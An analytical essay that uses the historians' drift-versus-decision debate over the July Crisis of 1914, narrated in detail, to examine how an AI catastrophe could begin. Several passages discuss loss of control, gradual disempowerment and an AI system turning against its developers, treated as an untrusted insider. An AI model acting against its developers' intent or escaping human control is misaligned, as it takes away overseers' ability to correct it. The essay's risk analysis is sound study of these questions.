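# Drift or decision: what the dispute over July 1914 shows about how an AI catastrophe could begin

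## What do drift and decision mean in an account of AI catastrophe?

An AI catastrophe is widespread and severe harm that artificial intelligence helps to bring about. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) gives the examples of several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global social and political order. Nothing on that scale has happened, so researchers work from accounts of how it could. In some accounts, many people and organizations take small steps that are sensible at the time but together lead to disaster. In others, a particular government, company, small group or AI system does something it could have left undone. Historians have argued over the same contrast for more than a century to explain how Europe went to war in the summer of 1914, and their dispute offers a way to test the AI accounts.

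### Threat models, drift and decision

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a harm could come about, which people use to decide what to watch and what to prevent. In computer security, a threat model assumes an attacker and traces how the attacker might get what they want. Some AI companies have kept that assumption. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company framework in which threat modelling means identifying how "different threat actors could leverage frontier AI" to produce a catastrophe. Chin objects that some AI risks have no clear threat actor, and so wants "threat modeling" kept distinct from "risk modeling". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe threat modelling more broadly, as a structured way of mapping how AI risks may materialize. The broader sense is the useful one here, because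 assuming an attacker rules out drift from the start.

In drift, many actors take separate steps that together lead to disaster, though no step is aimed at it or sufficient to cause it alone. A decision is a step taken by an identifiable actor who had an alternative, and the disaster would not have happened as it did without that step.

People make choices in both drift and decision. Every manager who connects a hospital's records to an AI model chooses to do so, but a thousand such choices may still amount to drift. A decision also does not have to aim at disaster. Someone who knowingly accepts some chance of a disaster they do not want is taking a calculated risk, and that can fully count as a decision.

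The two definitions also overlap. Suppose a dozen power companies hand control of their grids to the same AI model, which then fails and blacks out all twelve. No single company's handover was sufficient to cause this. But suppose one company supplied reserve power to the other eleven, and would have kept them running if it had stayed with human operators. Its handover was then necessary, so the blackout fits the definitions of both drift and decision.

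### What the choice of model changes

Developers who base a threat model on decisions test what a decision-maker could do with their product. The framework quoted above sets its risk thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so the developer checks one model against a list of things an attacker might want. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports that the vast majority of AI safety research has likewise dealt with a single AI system, and that evaluators test each system for dangerous capabilities in isolation from others.

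Drift would hardly show up in such tests. Detecting it requires measuring small changes across many places: how many firms depend on the same model, how often staff overrule it, and what its users have stopped doing for themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an analysis of posts on a forum for ChatGPT users, which found sharp increases in talk of attachment and emotional dependence nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported the phenomenon. This change was in the people using the model, whom a pre-release test does not examine.

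Whether a catastrophe came from drift or decision also affects who can be held responsible. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) classify the ways AI could harm a whole society by first asking whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If so, they ask whether its members expected a major impact, expected a substantial risk, and intended harm. If not, they call the situation "diffusion of responsibility", and a court or a voter has no such group to blame. Bengio and colleagues describe the legal side of this problem, in which victims may struggle to trace a harm to a specific design choice, and responsibility is spread over the model's developer, the firms that build applications on it, those who deploy them and the users. People therefore have an interest in whether a catastrophe is attributed to drift or decision, since someone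 hiding a bad decision has good reason to call it drift, and someone harmed by drift may want a culprit.

Drift and decision differ most in how people try to prevent the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from highly capable AI. Against misuse, the plan is to guard the model against theft, restrict who may use its dangerous capabilities and watch for attempts to get at them. Against a model that itself works against its developer's intent, the plan is better training and, if that fails, the precautions a firm would take against an untrusted insider. Each of these measures is meant to stop a particular person or system. The paper has a further category, "structural risks", for harms that arise among many people, organizations or AI systems and that nobody could have prevented simply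 by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls. That is very nearly drift, and Shah and colleagues leave it out of scope because such risks often call for new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply. This is a fair reason for a developer to give, but it means that a company can carry out its whole safety plan without addressing drift.

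*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) recommends different oversight for two kinds of catastrophe. For a sudden catastrophe caused by one superintelligent system, it recommends central control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced development and a coordinated emergency response. For harms that build up from many sources, it recommends a network of oversight bodies that each watch their own sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. A government could build both, and Kasirzadeh thinks it should. But the two need quite different staff, legal powers and data, and a government with money for only one would have to know which kind of catastrophe it was more worried about.

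### Speed and agency

Kasirzadeh's two types of catastrophe each combine speed and agency. The "decisive" type is abrupt and has a single identifiable cause, while the "accumulative" type is gradual and has many. Both scenarios are coherent, but speed and agency vary independently, which gives four combinations. Readers who see only these two will tend to infer, wrongly, that a slow catastrophe must be nobody's doing and a sudden one somebody's. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps such matters separate in its account of loss of control, meaning situations in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way back. It says that one system or many may drive loss of control, and that it may be accidental or intentional.

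Harm can build up slowly without anyone choosing it. Critch and Russell imagine a free program that predicts whether a person will be arrested within the year. Employers use it to screen applicants. People who resemble past offenders lose out on jobs, and some of them steal to get by. The police use the same program to direct their investigations, and the resulting arrests feed back into its predictions. Nobody in the story wants to create an underclass. The corresponding fear for society as a whole is called gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them, without any seizure of power.

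An AI catastrophe can also be slow and deliberate. A president who wants to rule without constraint might spend ten years replacing officials who might refuse an unlawful order, one ministry at a time, with AI systems that take instructions from the president's office. Each replacement would save money and follow a precedent. An outside observer would see ordinary automation of public administration, and could tell the plan from drift only by learning what the president intended.

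The "flash crash" of 2010 is a real, smaller-scale example of a sudden harm that nobody chose. Critch and Russell recount that trading algorithms from various companies interacted in a way that wiped over a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes, before people intervened and reversed the damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how a similar failure could spread much further if essential institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure, because they may then fail at the same time. Buying from different suppliers may not prevent this, since separately developed models may share vulnerabilities, as Bengio and colleagues note. Even so, a severe disruption from which people can recover is far less serious than human extinction.

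The remaining combination, sudden and chosen, is the one most people think of first. One example is a group releasing a biological weapon made with AI's help. Chin classes that risk as intentional, with a single agent and a direct path from the act to the deaths. An AI system that turns against its developers is another example, if we treat a machine as an actor with alternatives. Shah and colleagues come close to this when they define misalignment as an AI system "knowingly" causing harm its developer did not intend, though they add that they use the word in a very expansive sense. Readers who don't see a machine as an actor can still look for the decision among the people who built the system and let it run.

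Speed matters because it determines how long people have to respond. A slow path gives them time to notice, object and organize, and Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes gradual scenarios for leaving this out. Agency matters because it determines who should be warned. Both can change within a single account. In Kasirzadeh's illustration of the gradual type, the crisis builds for years through surveillance, unemployment and disinformation, then tips into catastrophe when a sudden, deliberate cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.

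### Four tests for a single step

Since a path can hold steps of both kinds, it makes sense to examine them one at a time. Four tests help:

- Alternative: did the actor have another course open, at a price it could have paid?
- Knowledge: what did the actor know or believe about where the step could lead?
- Replaceability: would another have done the same in the actor's place?
- Reversibility: could anyone undo the step once its results began to show?

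A hypothetical company, Alder, has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Its safety staff want six more weeks to check whether criminals could get round the model's safeguards. On a Thursday the chief executive hears that a rival will release a comparable model the following week, and Alder releases its own on Monday.

The chief executive could have waited, or could have begun with a small group of vetted users. Bengio and colleagues observe that delaying a release for further testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Waiting was still an alternative despite that risk, and the release fails this test only if waiting would have ruined the company.

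Whether the chief executive acted knowingly is less clear. The chief executive knew that the checks were unfinished but not what they would have shown, and could have found out by waiting. Critch and Russell's scheme puts a company that anticipated serious harm and went ahead for profit or influence under "willful indifference", and one that honestly expected no substantial risk under "worse than expected". The same release could fall under either, depending on what the chief executive expected that weekend. The chief executive's belief about the rival also matters, and it may have rested on a rumour.

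Replaceability is the hardest of the four. "In the actor's place" might mean another chief executive at the same company or another company in the market. If it means another company, Alder seems to have a good defence, because the rival would have released the same capability a few days later. Some developers reason this way when they judge a model by its marginal risk, which is how much its release adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. But if the rival was hurrying because of Alder, each chief executive can truthfully say that the other would have done it anyway. Tested separately, neither choice made much difference, yet if both had waited, neither model would have come out that month. Bengio and colleagues warn of a related effect, in which a series of releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can add up over time to a substantial increase in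 total risk.

Alder is invented, but the reasoning has a real counterpart. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities, to allow it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision. Under such a rule, one company's standard of care depends partly on how its least careful competitor behaves.

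Whether anyone could undo the release depends on its form. If Alder runs the model on its own computers, it can withdraw access or tighten the safeguards the next morning, although attackers will keep whatever flaws they have already found. Failing to withdraw the model would then be a further step, with its own alternatives and someone responsible for it. If Alder published the model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run a copy, nobody can recall them, so the outcome depends entirely on what happened on Monday.

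So Alder's release looks like a decision on the first two tests, but it is doubtful on the third, which depends on what the rival actually planned and why. An investigator would need both companies' internal messages from that week, which outsiders seldom see.

Historians do have material of this kind for 1914. The July Crisis, which ran from the Sarajevo murders of 28 June to Britain's entry into the war on 4 August, left telegrams, minutes and diaries from every major capital, and the archives are open. The outcome was disastrous for nearly all who took part, including the German, Austro-Hungarian and Russian monarchies, which had all fallen by the end of 1918, so it is hard to explain the war as a plan that worked. Historians have used the same facts to argue for both drift and decision. Some see governments that reacted to one another until none of them could stop, while others see a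 few men who had alternatives, understood the danger and went ahead. We can check the documents for evidence that supports each reading and evidence that is hard to reconcile with it, which is much harder to do for a catastrophe that has not happened.

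## What happened between the Sarajevo murders and the general war?

Six states counted as great powers in 1914. Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy formed the Triple Alliance. Russia and France had their own military alliance, and Britain was on friendly terms with both but had not promised to fight for either. Contemporaries called these three the Triple Entente. Serbia, a small kingdom on Austria-Hungary's southern border, belonged to neither group, though Russia's rulers saw themselves as protectors of the Slavs, including the Serbs.

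Only five, eight or perhaps ten people in each of these states could take it to war, according to Hamilton and Herwig's *Decisions for War, 1914–1917* (2004). In Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia, the monarch and his chosen advisers had the power to declare war. In France the choice fell largely to the president and the premier, and in Britain a majority of the cabinet had to agree. Austria-Hungary was two states with a shared monarch and foreign minister but separate premiers, so the foreign minister also had to persuade the Hungarian premier.

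### Sarajevo and the blank check

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a nineteen-year-old Bosnian Serb, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and his wife Sophie during their visit to Sarajevo, the capital of Bosnia. Austria-Hungary had annexed Bosnia in 1908, and Serbian nationalists wanted it for Serbia. Chance played a large part in the killings, as Annika Mombauer recounts in *July Crisis 1914* (1914-1918-online). An accomplice's bomb had already missed the archduke that morning. His hosts then changed the route, but apparently nobody told the leading driver. He took a wrong turning, and the archduke's car stopped in front of Princip.

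The conspirators had trained in Belgrade, the Serbian capital, and carried weapons from a Serbian state arsenal. They were backed by the Black Hand, a secret society of Serbian officers that included Dragutin Dimitrijević, known as Apis, the head of military intelligence. The Serbian government had not approved the plot, but it is less certain how much the prime minister, Nikola Pašić, knew about it. Pašić denied any prior knowledge, though Mombauer concludes that his government knew and had tried to prevent the attack. Officials in Vienna blamed Serbia at once, with little evidence.

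Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, chief of the Austro-Hungarian general staff, demanded mobilization against Serbia the next day. The foreign minister, Count Leopold von Berchtold, at first preferred to demand steps such as dismissing the police chief and dissolving certain organizations. By the afternoon of 30 June, according to Samuel Williamson's *Berchtold, Leopold Graf* (1914-1918-online, 2016), Berchtold had concluded that only a military showdown would end the Serbian threat. The emperor, Franz Joseph, agreed, provided that the German and Hungarian governments gave full support.

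Berchtold sent an envoy, Count Alexander Hoyos, to Berlin to get the German half of that support. On 5 July the Austro-Hungarian ambassador, Szögyény-Marich, took Hoyos's papers to lunch with Kaiser Wilhelm II. According to his telegram, *The “Blank Check”*, the Kaiser said before the meal that he had to reckon with a serious complication in Europe and would give no definite answer until he had seen his chancellor. After lunch, he authorized the ambassador to report that Austria-Hungary could count on Germany's full support, even if war with Russia followed. He thought Russia "not at all ready for war" and the moment favourable.

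The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, confirmed the promise the next day. His telegram, *Germany's 'Blank Cheque' to Austria-Hungary, 6 July 1914*, left the quarrel with Serbia entirely to Vienna and set no conditions. Historians call this promise the blank check. The German ambassador in Vienna had been warning the Austrians against hasty steps until the Kaiser read his report and called the warnings "very stupid".

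Mombauer, in *Guilt or Responsibility?*, says historians dispute whether the Germans also pushed Austria-Hungary to act. Berlin kept asking Vienna when it would move. Williamson (1993), in *Confrontation with Serbia*, reads these messages as a sign that the delay puzzled the Germans, and argues that Vienna took the first initiative. If he is right that Berchtold had made up his mind by 30 June, the plan for war did not originate in Berlin. Germany's promise still gave Berchtold an argument to use on his colleagues.

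### Tisza's objection and the wait for the ultimatum

Berchtold met the ministers of both halves of the empire on 7 July. According to the minutes, the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Protokoll des zu Wien am 7. Juli 1914 abgehaltenen Ministerrates*, he asked them whether the time had come to make Serbia harmless for good. He said that a war with Serbia could lead to war with Russia, but he expected the empire's position to worsen the longer it waited.

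István Tisza, the Hungarian premier, refused to consent to a surprise attack. He wanted hard demands that Serbia could meet. If Serbia accepted them, the empire would have a striking diplomatic success. If it refused, he too would support a war, but one that left a smaller Serbia, since he believed Russia would fight to the death to prevent Serbia's destruction. He called a European war a terrible calamity, and proposed bringing Bulgaria into the Triple Alliance as a counterweight to Serbia and Romania.

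Berchtold replied that diplomatic success had not ended Serbia's hostility. Only the previous autumn, Serbia had withdrawn its troops from Albania under an ultimatum, and it had remained hostile. Count Karl von Stürgkh, the Austrian premier, warned that Germany might not offer such unreserved support a second time. By the end of the morning, everyone except Tisza agreed that a purely diplomatic success would be worthless and that the demands should be harsh enough that Serbia could be expected to refuse. Tisza won one concession, that the army would not mobilize until Serbia had rejected an ultimatum.

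The next day he wrote to Franz Joseph that an attack on Serbia would bring in Russia "and with it a world war", as quoted in Mental Floss' *The Ultimatum Plan*. He gave way on 14 July, after an assurance that the empire would annex no Balkan territory. Williamson thinks the German promise influenced him less than warnings that Romania, with Serbian backing, might threaten Transylvania, then part of Hungary.

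Rauchensteiner (2014), in *The First World War*, holds Tisza responsible for preventing earlier action, but Tisza's resistance cannot explain the nine days between his consent and the ultimatum. Williamson points instead to the harvest. The army let soldiers go home in midsummer to bring in the crops, and on 6 July Conrad learned that large parts of the units at Budapest, Graz, Cracow and several other cities were away, and that the last of them would not return until 25 July. Recalling them early would have caused confusion on the railways and alerted every other government.

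Berchtold also had a diplomatic reason to wait. Raymond Poincaré, the French president, was on a state visit to St Petersburg, the Russian capital, until 23 July. Berchtold advised Franz Joseph that an ultimatum during the visit would let Poincaré and the Tsar discuss it in person, making France and Russia more likely to go to war. So he waited until Poincaré was at sea. Meanwhile, leading men in Vienna and Berlin went on holiday to keep up an appearance of calm.

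The French and Russians had heard rumours of some action against Serbia, and they agreed during the visit to oppose it firmly. They do not seem to have discussed what redress for the murders they would accept. Historians still argue over whether Poincaré pressed the Russians to stand firm or only assured them of French support.

### The ultimatum and Serbia's reply

Baron Wladimir von Giesl, Austria-Hungary's envoy in Belgrade, handed over the note at 6 p.m. on 23 July and gave Serbia forty-eight hours to answer. It required the Serbian government to publish a condemnation of efforts to detach territory from Austria-Hungary, suppress hostile publications, dismiss officers and officials involved in propaganda, arrest two named men, and let Austro-Hungarian officials take part in an enquiry into the plot. Giesl had orders to break off relations whatever the Serbs replied.

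Pašić was away campaigning for an election. A Russian diplomat reported that evening, in a telegram reproduced by Project Rastko, that the minister who received the note had asked for Russia's help and said no Serbian government could accept the demands.

Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, thought war unavoidable as soon as he read Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia. The *Russian Memorandum of Advice to Serbia (1914)*, in the World War I Document Archive, records the more cautious resolutions that he and the other ministers passed on 24 July. They resolved to ask Vienna for more time so that the powers could examine the evidence from Sarajevo. If Serbia could not defend itself, they would advise it not to resist an invasion but to entrust its fate to the great powers. They would also ask Tsar Nicholas II to consent to mobilizing four military districts and the Black Sea fleet,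 "according to the progress of events". The Tsar added the Baltic fleet in his own hand, although Germany had a Baltic coast and Austria-Hungary did not.

Accounts differ on when Russia took its first military steps, which bears on who moved first. Williamson says Russia began recalling troops on 24 July, before any other great power. Mombauer says the government decided on its first measures on 25 July and they took effect early the next morning. The accounts may differ partly over what counts as a step, since the ministers had told the war minister on the 24th to start gathering stores immediately. The measures of 26 July opened what the Russians called the "period preparatory to war", which they insisted did not make war unavoidable.

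Serbia replied on 25 July, shortly before the deadline. To general surprise, it accepted almost all the demands on paper, though often in evasive terms. It would not accept the form of enquiry Vienna wanted, which would have led investigators to Apis. Some historians think the prospect of Russian support made the reply firmer. Mombauer doubts that any Serbian prime minister could have accepted everything. Giesl left Belgrade the same evening, and Serbia and Austria-Hungary both ordered mobilization.

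Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, saw the reply as a basis for a settlement. On 26 July he proposed that Britain, France, Germany and Italy hold a conference in London. The powers had met there during the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913, when Berchtold had used the conference to keep Serbia from gaining access to the sea. This time Bethmann Hollweg gave Grey's efforts only half-hearted support, and Berchtold did not take them up. Berchtold got Franz Joseph to declare war on Serbia on 28 July because, Williamson explains, he feared that outside intervention would block the war. Williamson dates the first shots around Belgrade to that night, while Hamilton and Herwig date the start of hostilities to a bombardment of the city on the 29th.

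### "Halt in Belgrade" and the mobilization orders

The Kaiser had by now read the Serbian reply and thought every reason for war had gone. He proposed that the Austro-Hungarian army occupy Belgrade, just across the border, and hold it as security while the powers negotiated. This "Halt in Belgrade" proposal would give Austria-Hungary a visible victory without the conquest of Serbia. Bethmann Hollweg did not press Vienna hard to accept it until the night of 29 July, when he could see that Britain might join a European war.

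After Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, the Russian government had to choose between partial and general mobilization. Partial mobilization would call up only the districts meant for use against Austria-Hungary. General mobilization would call up the whole army and move it to its war positions, including those facing Germany. The generals argued that a partial mobilization would disrupt the arrangements for a general one and leave Russia exposed if Germany entered the war later.

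Tsar Nicholas signed an order for general mobilization on 29 July and then withdrew it, as China Daily (2014) recounts. His cousin, the Kaiser, had appealed to him by telegram to keep out of the conflict. Nicholas let the partial mobilization go ahead.

Martel (2014), in *The month that changed the world*, follows the next day, Thursday 30 July, almost hour by hour. It began when Kaiser Wilhelm read a telegram from Tsar Nicholas, which mentioned that Russia had decided on its military measures five days earlier. Nicholas meant to reassure him, describing the measures as a defence against Austria-Hungary's preparations. Wilhelm took the telegram as proof that the Tsar had "secretly mobilized behind my back" while asking him to mediate, and said he could no longer mediate.

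The German ambassador gave Berchtold the chancellor's message at breakfast in Vienna. In it, the chancellor argued that Austria-Hungary could get guarantees of Serbia's future conduct "without unleashing a world war" by occupying Belgrade and accepting mediation, and that it could not refuse all negotiation. Berchtold listened "pale and silent". He then told the Russians that he was willing to talk but would not yield on any point of the note to Serbia.

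Russia announced its partial mobilization at noon. Within hours Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, pleaded with the Austrians to mobilize fully against Russia and promised that Germany would follow at once. He was urging Vienna to prepare for a European war on the same day that the German chancellor urged it to negotiate. Franz Joseph ordered general mobilization on 31 July.

The Tsar was under similar pressure. The war minister and the chief of staff tried by telephone to persuade him that partial mobilization was a mistake, but he would not change his mind. Sazonov went to see him at 3 p.m. and argued that the Germans were set on war, since they could easily have restrained the Austrians had they wanted peace. Nicholas gave way, and the decree for general mobilization went out at 5 p.m.

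Shortly before midnight a telegram from King George V reached the Kaiser. It proposed that Austria-Hungary content itself with Belgrade and some neighbouring territory as a pledge, while Britain tried to get Russia and France to suspend their preparations. Wilhelm noted with pleasure that this matched his own suggestion to Vienna that evening, which he had made despite his outburst in the morning. Russia had issued its decree about seven hours before the telegram arrived.

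### Germany's ultimatums, Belgium and the British cabinet

On 31 July Germany demanded that Russia suspend its military measures by noon the next day, and asked France whether it would stay neutral. The official Russian account, Vancouver Island University's *The July Crisis*, maintains that Russia was still willing to accept any settlement that met its conditions. But the Tsar did not suspend mobilization. On the afternoon of 1 August Germany and France both ordered general mobilization, and that evening Germany declared war on Russia.

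The French government had tried to avoid appearing to start the war. On 30 July ministers had agreed to send troops towards the German frontier but keep them ten kilometres back from it, over the objections of the army's chief, Joseph Joffre, who feared this would harm his offensive plan. According to Martel, the ministers wanted the public to see "the Germans put themselves in the wrong".

Germany's war plan sent most of its army west, through neutral Belgium, to defeat France before turning on Russia. On 1 August the German ambassador in London misunderstood the British position, and Berlin began to hope that Britain would stay neutral. The Kaiser wanted to send the army only east, but Moltke objected that he could not improvise a new deployment. The misunderstanding soon came to light. For those who think Europe drifted into war, a central issue is how much choice such plans left.

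German troops entered Luxembourg on 2 August, and that evening Germany demanded passage through Belgium. The Belgian government refused. On 3 August Germany declared war on France. History of War's *3 August 1914* relates that Germany justified the declaration by claiming a French aircraft had bombed the railway near Karlsruhe and Nuremberg. No such raid had taken place. According to Martel, Germany informed the Belgian government at 6 a.m. on 4 August that German troops would cross the border.

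For most of July the British cabinet had been preoccupied with Ireland, where civil war seemed possible. Most ministers would not fight over Serbia, and Grey feared that a promise of support would make France and Russia readier to risk war. He therefore refused to say what Britain would do. But he rejected Bethmann Hollweg's offer to take no French territory in Europe if Britain stayed neutral. The offer did not cover France's colonies, and Grey objected that Germany could still crush France so badly that France would no longer be a great power.

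By the first days of August, Grey was ready to resign if the cabinet would not support France and Russia. Germany's demand on Belgium, whose neutrality Britain had guaranteed by treaty in 1839, gave reluctant ministers a reason to agree. They decided to insist that Germany withdraw it, and Martel reports that Grey told the French ambassador "it will be war" if Germany refused. Germany refused, and Britain declared war on 4 August. Italy stayed neutral. Austria-Hungary, whose quarrel with Serbia had started the crisis, did not declare war on Russia until 6 August.

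### The main decision points

| Date | Who decided | Step taken | What they knew or believed | Alternative available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 July | Wilhelm II, Bethmann Hollweg | Blank check to Austria-Hungary | War with Russia might follow, but Russia was not ready | Advise caution, or attach conditions |
| 7–14 July | Berchtold and the ministers, Franz Joseph, finally Tisza | Ultimatum meant for refusal | War with Serbia could bring in Russia | Tisza's hard demands that Serbia could meet |
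| 24–26 July | Nicholas II, Sazonov and the ministers | Preparatory military measures | Serbia could hardly accept the ultimatum | Diplomacy alone |
| 25 July | Pašić and his ministers | Acceptance of most demands, with evasions | A full enquiry could expose Apis | Accept everything |
| 28 July | Berchtold, Franz Joseph | War on Serbia | Serbia had conceded most points, and Grey was seeking mediation | Grey's conference |
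| 30 July | Nicholas II, at Sazonov's urging | General mobilization | German leaders had warned that it could mean war | Keep to partial mobilization |
| 31 July–1 August | Wilhelm II, Bethmann Hollweg, Moltke | Ultimatum to Russia, then war | Russia was mobilizing, and the German plan required an attack on France | Keep negotiating over "Halt in Belgrade" |
| 2–4 August | British cabinet | War on Germany | Germany had demanded passage through Belgium | Stay neutral |

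## What is the case that Europe drifted into war?

David Lloyd George wrote in his memoirs in 1933 that Europe "slithered over the brink into the boiling cauldron of war". He had been chancellor of the exchequer in the cabinet that took Britain into the war, and became prime minister at the end of 1916. Mombauer quotes the line to illustrate the consensus of the 1930s that impersonal forces, rather than any particular government, had caused the war. Lloyd George himself stressed the alliances, which had drawn one state after another into a quarrel between two.

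### From war guilt to impersonal forces

During the war, each government maintained that it was defending itself, and some of the earliest attempts to blame a system came from the war's opponents. 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war, describes two of them in its history of the debate. In September 1915, socialists from around Europe met in Zimmerwald, Switzerland, and issued a manifesto that set aside the question of "immediate responsibility" and called the war a product of imperialism. In Britain, E. D. Morel and the Union of Democratic Control blamed secret diplomacy. Each explanation supported a remedy that its proponents already wanted, which was revolution for the socialists and parliamentary control of foreign policy for Morel and the Union.

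In 1919 the victors wrote into the Treaty of Versailles that Germany accepted responsibility for the losses of a war that it and its allies had "imposed" on them. The German Foreign Office set up a section to fight that clause and published more than forty volumes of pre-war diplomatic documents. These began in the 1870s, as did the French series. A historian who reads through forty years of rivalry is likely to find causes throughout the period, and 1914-1918-online argues that the early starting date did encourage people to see the war as the likely product of a flawed international order. The section also funded foreign historians, including William Dawson of Britain, who had blamed Prussian militarism during the war but came to stress the anarchy among states.

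None of this makes the consensus false, but it shows how many people found it convenient. In *New Light on 1914?* (2017), by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, the historian Marc Trachtenberg remarks that people have always liked the idea that events overwhelmed the politicians, because it clears the political leaders of every country of blame. Lloyd George was one of those leaders. But not everyone who read the published documents agreed with him. Pierre Renouvin, a French historian who had lost his left arm in the war, concluded from them that the German and Austro-Hungarian leaders were primarily responsible.

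The alliances explain less than Lloyd George thought. Italy stayed out although it belonged to the Triple Alliance, and Britain went in without an alliance with France or Russia. Herwig (2011), in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?*, describes the war's spread from Austria-Hungary and Serbia to the other powers as "a linked series of decisions", which fits those two cases better than the idea that alliances pulled states into war.

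The other impersonal forces had existed for years without producing a general war. 1914-1918-online's *The Way to War* counts six wars and three major international crises between 1898 and 1914, along with an arms race and growing nationalism, but does not find that they made war inevitable. The historian Sean McMeekin, whom Mombauer quotes, says that the arms race and mass conscription were no less advanced in the crises of 1908–09 and 1912–13, and that France and Russia had been allies since 1894. Such conditions may have made a European war possible, but they cannot explain why it broke out in August 1914 and not in 1909 or 1912.

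### Taylor's timetables and Clark's sleepwalkers

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor proposed a more specific cause for the drift in *War by Timetable* (1969). Claremont Review of Books' *Russian War Guilt* summarizes this type of explanation as the view that railway timetables left politicians no real choice about going to war. Barbara Tuchman had told a similar story in *The Guns of August* (1962), in which heads of state try to back away from the brink "but the pull of military schedules dragged them forward".

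Taylor, the historian most closely linked with the timetable explanation, had earlier offered two explanations that blamed particular people. In 1945 he argued that the German elite saw war as a way out of its troubles at home. Claremont Review of Books treats his *The Struggle for Mastery in Europe* (1954) as perhaps the most influential account to blame the international system, but according to 1914-1918-online, the book blamed the incompetence of Wilhelm II and Bethmann Hollweg and the aggressive ambitions of the German generals.

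Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) did more than any other recent book to revive the idea of drift, mostly because of its title. Unlike sleepwalkers, the politicians Clark describes generally know what they are doing. According to a New York Review of Books review of several centenary books, Clark asks how the war came about rather than why, and personal factors are prominent in his answer. One is that Raymond Poincaré had just begun to restore the authority of the French presidency and happened to be visiting Russia at the critical moment. Clark accuses the Russian government of playing a devious and risky game. The Austrians come closest to sleepwalking, and he likens them to hedgehogs crossing a highway "with their eyes averted from the rushing traffic".

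Clark argues that leaders in many capitals made many decisions, and that historians should stop looking for one guilty state. He calls the crisis "the fruit of a shared political culture", and according to Mombauer he shows convincingly that there were warmongers in every capital. Much of this fits the definition of drift, since the steps were separate and hardly any could have produced a European war alone. But the people who took them are identifiable, and they had alternatives. Clark himself makes a strong claim about one group of ministers when he says that the Russian leaders "greatly increased the likelihood of a general European war" by the military measures of 24 and 25 July.

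Several historians have attacked the title of Clark's *The Sleepwalkers*. Martel insists that the men of 1914 "did not walk in their sleep", and Michael Epkenhans, a German historian, wants his colleagues to stop using the word. A better objection to the book itself is that Clark leaves out much of the evidence of German scheming before the war. Mombauer thinks Clark's picture of Germany would have been less favourable if he had included that evidence, so the even spread of responsibility is partly a result of what he selected. German readers still welcomed the book, and had bought about 200,000 copies by April 2014. In a January 2014 survey by the magazine *Stern*, 58 percent of Germans blamed every country that took part, and 19 percent thought Germany bore the main responsibility.

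### How Russian mobilization pressed Germany

Taylor's railway timetables deserve a closer look than the title of Clark's book, because they offer a mechanism that we can check.

In 1914, armies kept only some of their men in uniform. To mobilize, a state called up its reservists, equipped them at depots, and sent them by rail, with their horses, guns and fodder, to assembly areas near the frontier. Staff officers spent years fitting the trains onto the available lines, and they kept revising the schedule, so no version was final. Such a schedule works well unless someone changes it halfway, because a train that stops or turns round blocks those behind it.

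Germany expected to fight France and Russia together but was not strong enough to attack both at once. Russia had longer distances to cover and fewer railways, so its army would take longer to assemble. The German general staff therefore planned to leave the eastern border lightly defended and defeat France first. Historians call this the Schlieffen Plan, after Moltke's predecessor as chief of staff. It required German troops to seize the Belgian fortress city of Liège within days of mobilization, so German mobilization led almost directly to an attack, while other powers could mobilize and wait. For this reason, Luigi Albertini, an Italian newspaper editor who wrote the most detailed early study of the war's origins, placed the "final, definite responsibility" on the German military planners.

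Russian preparations alarmed Berlin because Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could bring its full strength to bear. Suppose, to use invented figures, that Germany needs forty days from its own mobilization to defeat France, and that Russia needs forty-five days to reach full strength. If both begin on the same day, Germany has five days to spare. If Russia begins six days earlier and Germany does nothing, that margin is gone before the first battle. Germany could start sooner, or it could send more troops east, which would weaken the attack on France and probably ruin it. Each day of Russian measures therefore worsened Germany's position, even if the Russians meant them only as a precaution. On 28 July Moltke warned that the military situation was becoming "from day to day more unfavorable for us".

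The Russians had the opposite incentive, which was to prepare as much as possible before the Germans reacted. Trachtenberg cites a Russian document from November 1912 that recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to quiet the enemy's fears while the army prepared. Ministers tried to keep the measures of 24 and 25 July 1914 secret. On 29 July Sazonov falsely assured the German ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany. The next day the French, who would face most of the German army until the Russians were ready, urged the Russians to continue their preparations while saying that they were slowing them for the sake of peace.

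The Germans learned of the Russian preparations anyway. In 1976 the historian Ulrich Trumpener showed that the army authorities in Berlin had more and better information about them than the published diplomatic records suggest. His article makes it easier to see the German generals' demands for action as a response to what they were learning, rather than as the plain eagerness for war that some historians had seen.

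The drift reading is most convincing here, because war could come about this way without anyone wanting it. A Russian general who hopes for peace will still want a head start in case peace fails, and a German general who also hopes for peace will still be frightened when he discovers it, more so because the Russians tried to hide it.

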